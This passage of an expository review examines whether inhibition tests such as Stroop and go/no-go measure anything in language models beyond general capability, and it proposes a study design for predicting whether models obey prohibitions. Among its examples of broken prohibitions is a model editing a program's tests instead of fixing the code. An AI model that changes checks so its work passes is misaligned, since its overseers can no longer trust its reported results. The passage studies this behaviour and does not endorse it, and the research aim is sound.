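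On the flanker task, interference was reliably greater than in people only among the 18 models that passed the gate on congruent trials, where it was about six times the human figure. The other 36 did so poorly on congruent trials that conflicting arrows could not lower their accuracy much further. Passing is still weak evidence that a model understood the task, because the arrows on a congruent trial all point the same way and a model could answer correctly by reporting any of them.

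Models also differed widely on the go/no-go task. Their average false-alarm rate of 25.4 percent was not reliably different from the human rate, but the nine largest models made no false alarms, so the other 45 must have averaged about 30 percent.

These nine models did better than people on the go/no-go task but showed more Stroop and flanker interference on average. A minority of the models account for the higher averages, since only three had more Stroop interference than people and only four had more flanker interference. An analysis of all 54 models found no reliable relationship between size and Stroop interference, so the low figure for the largest models may not hold for other large models.

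Every comparison in the table is limited because no people took the text versions. Someone who could read each colour word and type PRESS or WITHHOLD without a time limit might also make no false alarms, so the large models' perfect scores don't show that they have better control than people. On the Stroop task, testing people on the text version would probably make the models look worse by comparison, since people would have more time to pick out the colour label.

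*CogBattery* has other limits. It tested no closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and recorded only one answer per trial. Some of the material was already public, and the researchers did not check whether it was in the models' training data. They also chose the main measure for each task after seeing initial results.

### Whether models' scores group by ability

*CogBattery* gave each model one score on each of 13 tasks to see which tasks ranked the models similarly. It then calculated the first principal component, the weighted combination of the scores that captures the most variation between models. This component captured 39 percent of the variation and correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Much of what the tasks had in common was therefore closely tied to model size.

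This can make unrelated tasks look connected. Digit span, a test of repeating lists of numbers, correlated with Stroop accuracy at 0.44 in models but only 0.06 in people. A tester who found a correlation of 0.44 between Stroop and go/no-go scores could easily take it as evidence of an inhibition ability, even though Stroop accuracy correlated just as strongly with a memory task.

The researchers also tested whether the usual psychological groupings added anything. They sorted the tasks into working memory, cognitive control, episodic memory (remembering particular events or lists), social reasoning and metacognition (judging one's own answers). The cognitive control group contained the Stroop, flanker and go/no-go tasks. They then left out one model family at a time and predicted its score on each task in two ways:

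- from a general component based on the other 12 tasks
- from that component plus the average score on the other tasks in the same group

If the Stroop, flanker and go/no-go tasks share an ability beyond general capability, flanker and go/no-go scores should improve predictions of Stroop scores. Across all tasks, adding the group average reduced prediction error by 3.0 percent, with an interval from −5.9 to 6.0 percent. The researchers repeated this with all 600,600 ways of sorting 13 tasks into groups of the same sizes. About 15 percent of these groupings reduced error at least as much as the psychological one.

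A simulation suggests that the test could have detected a grouping as strong as the one in people. In 97 of 100 simulated sets of scores with a grouping of about that strength, no more than 5 percent of the alternative groupings matched the correct one. Noise is also unlikely to explain why the test did not detect such a grouping, since the scores had reliabilities of 0.87 to 0.999, except for 0.52 on the betting task. The reliabilities partly reflect differences in model size, but so do the correlations between tasks.

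However, most of this analysis is about overall performance. The Stroop and flanker scores averaged accuracy over congruent and incongruent trials, so a model could do well by being good at the task in general. The researchers also tried the main measure from each task, such as interference or false alarms, and the groups again gave no reliable improvement (−2.0 percent, with an interval from −5.1 to 0.5). This result is more relevant to inhibition, but the test judged all five groups together, so the three cognitive control tasks could still share something that the other groups obscured.

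The comparison with people is uncertain too. *CogBattery* used data from 345 people who had done five of the tasks, covering working memory and cognitive control, in a 2019 study by Eisenberg and colleagues. In people, correlations between tasks were on average 0.16 higher within a group than between groups, while in models they were 0.02 lower. But the interval for the gap between these two figures ran from −0.10 to 0.37, which includes zero, so the tasks may group in models much as they do in people.

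Other tasks may reveal groupings that these do not. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) found in *The First Few Tokens Matter* that two suppression tasks correlated at 0.74 across twelve models. The suppression tasks' correlations with tasks that required adding or restyling text were mostly negative, averaging −0.29.

### Predicting behaviour outside the test

A company choosing a model usually cares less about whether two laboratory tasks agree than about whether the model will obey its instructions. Some evidence suggests that inhibition scores predict other behaviour in people. Friedman and Miyake found that their combined factor for withholding responses and ignoring distractors was related to how often people reported everyday lapses, such as being distracted from one household job by another. Self-reports are an imperfect measure of behaviour because people may forget their lapses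 or not admit them.

Miyake and colleagues used a more direct test, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, in which people move disks between pegs to reach a target arrangement. The best move sometimes takes a disk away from its final peg, so people have to resist a move that looks like progress. Students with higher scores on the inhibition factor solved the puzzles in fewer moves, with a standardised coefficient of 0.37. When the analysis also included shifting and updating, the coefficient was 0.33 but no longer statistically significant, so the result is consistent with a specific role for inhibition but does not establish one.

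No study appears to have tested whether a language model's inhibition score predicts its compliance with prohibitions in ordinary tasks after accounting for general capability. Forbidden-word experiments measure compliance directly, but Rana tested only one model, so the results can't show whether a score predicts differences between models.

*Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) comes closer. It gave small language models familiar tasks with instructions that conflicted with the usual goal, then scored the replies against the usual correct answers. For example, a prompt could ask for the opposite of the correct label for a film review. A model that gives the correct label does the familiar task well but fails to follow the instruction. The study compared both abilities across model sizes, since a larger model can improve at the task without improving at following the instruction.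 It did not use a separate inhibition test to predict the failures, but its method could be used to measure the behaviour that such a test would try to predict.

*The Pushback Paradox* (2026) offers another possible outcome measure, based on the marshmallow experiment, in which children could have one marshmallow immediately or two if they waited. In one conversation, the user tells the model to take the reward when waiting would bring a larger one. In another, the user tells it to wait when waiting would bring a smaller one. A model that always waits follows only the second instruction, so using both conversations separates compliance from a general preference for waiting. Tests of prohibitions need a similar check, because a model that rarely acts can appear to obey them well.

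### How to test prediction

A convincing test would use ordinary tasks unlike the inhibition tests, include a good measure of general capability, and check the prediction on whole model families left out when fitting it.

#### The behaviour to predict

The outcome measure should be how often a model breaks a prohibition in the kind of work people give it. A tester could ask models to summarise a report without naming the company, fix a program without editing its tests, or answer a question without searching the web. Each request also needs a version without the prohibition, to confirm that the model would usually do what is forbidden.

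A third version should give a positive instruction of similar difficulty, such as putting every figure in the summary in euros. If an inhibition score predicts compliance with positive instructions and with prohibitions equally well, it probably measures instruction following in general.

The prohibited action should also have no good justification. Oberauer notes that everyday distractions often serve some other goal, so giving in to them may not be a failure of control. Similarly, a model that edits a program's tests because one contains an obvious mistake may be trying to help. The tester can avoid this problem by checking that the tests are correct and that the model can fix the program without changing them.

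Any software that blocks forbidden responses has to be turned off during the test. When Candussio and colleagues used software to block forbidden words in their Taboo game, Gemma 3 4B complied on up to 98.5 percent of cards. A company might reasonably use such a filter, but results obtained with it are weak evidence of how well the model itself can withhold a word.

#### The capability baseline

General capability alone could make inhibition scores correlate with compliance. A partial correlation estimates what remains after accounting for it. If i is the inhibition score, b is compliance and g is general capability, then

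partial correlation = (r_ib − r_ig × r_bg) / √[(1 − r_ig²)(1 − r_bg²)]

where each r is the correlation between two of the measures. Suppose inhibition and compliance correlate at 0.70, and each correlates with capability at 0.80. The partial correlation is (0.70 − 0.64)/0.36 = 0.17. What looked like a strong link mostly came from capability.

Controlling for capability with a noisy measure removes only part of its influence. Suppose inhibition and compliance each correlate 0.80 with capability and are related only through it. Their correlation is then 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64, and the true partial correlation is zero. If the benchmark that measures capability has a reliability of 0.80, its correlations with inhibition and compliance fall to about 0.72. The estimated partial correlation is then (0.64 − 0.512)/(1 − 0.512) = 0.26 instead of zero.

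The baseline should therefore combine several benchmarks, including one for ordinary instruction following. Parameter counts are a poor substitute, since companies often don't publish them and two models of the same size can differ greatly in capability. All the measures should use the same reasoning and tool settings, because a difference in settings could otherwise produce the correlation.

#### Leaving out families and tasks

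The tester first predicts violation rates from the capability baseline, using data from every model family except one, and checks the predictions on the family left out. After doing this for each family, the tester repeats the procedure with the inhibition scores added. The tester leaves out whole families rather than single models because a close relative in the remaining data could make the predictions look better than they would be for an unfamiliar model.

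The tester should also add a comparison score that involves no conflict, such as accuracy on congruent trials. These invented results show why.

| Information used for the prediction | Typical error in predicting the violation rate of a left-out family |
|---|---|
| Capability baseline | 9.0 points |
| Baseline and congruent accuracy | 8.3 points |
| Baseline and interference effect | 8.2 points |

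Adding the interference effect reduces the error by about 9 percent. But adding congruent accuracy reduces it almost as much, so most of the improvement could come from general skill that the baseline missed. If congruent accuracy had left the error at 9.0 points, the evidence for inhibition would be much stronger.

The tester should also leave some types of ordinary task out of the fitting and use them to check the prediction. For instance, a prediction fitted to bans on using certain words and on editing files could be checked on bans against web searches. A score that predicts only how well models follow word bans may still be useful for that purpose, but it doesn't support a claim about prohibitions in general. Withheld tool calls are a particularly good check because the outcome is an action, while the inhibition tests can use words.

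The number of model families limits what such a study can detect. With 23 families, as in *CogBattery*, a partial correlation between family averages, adjusted for one capability score, has to reach about 0.42 to be statistically significant, so a study of this size would usually miss a true correlation of 0.2. Testing more models from the same families would make each family's average more precise, but the study could still miss a modest correlation because the number of independent families would stay the same.
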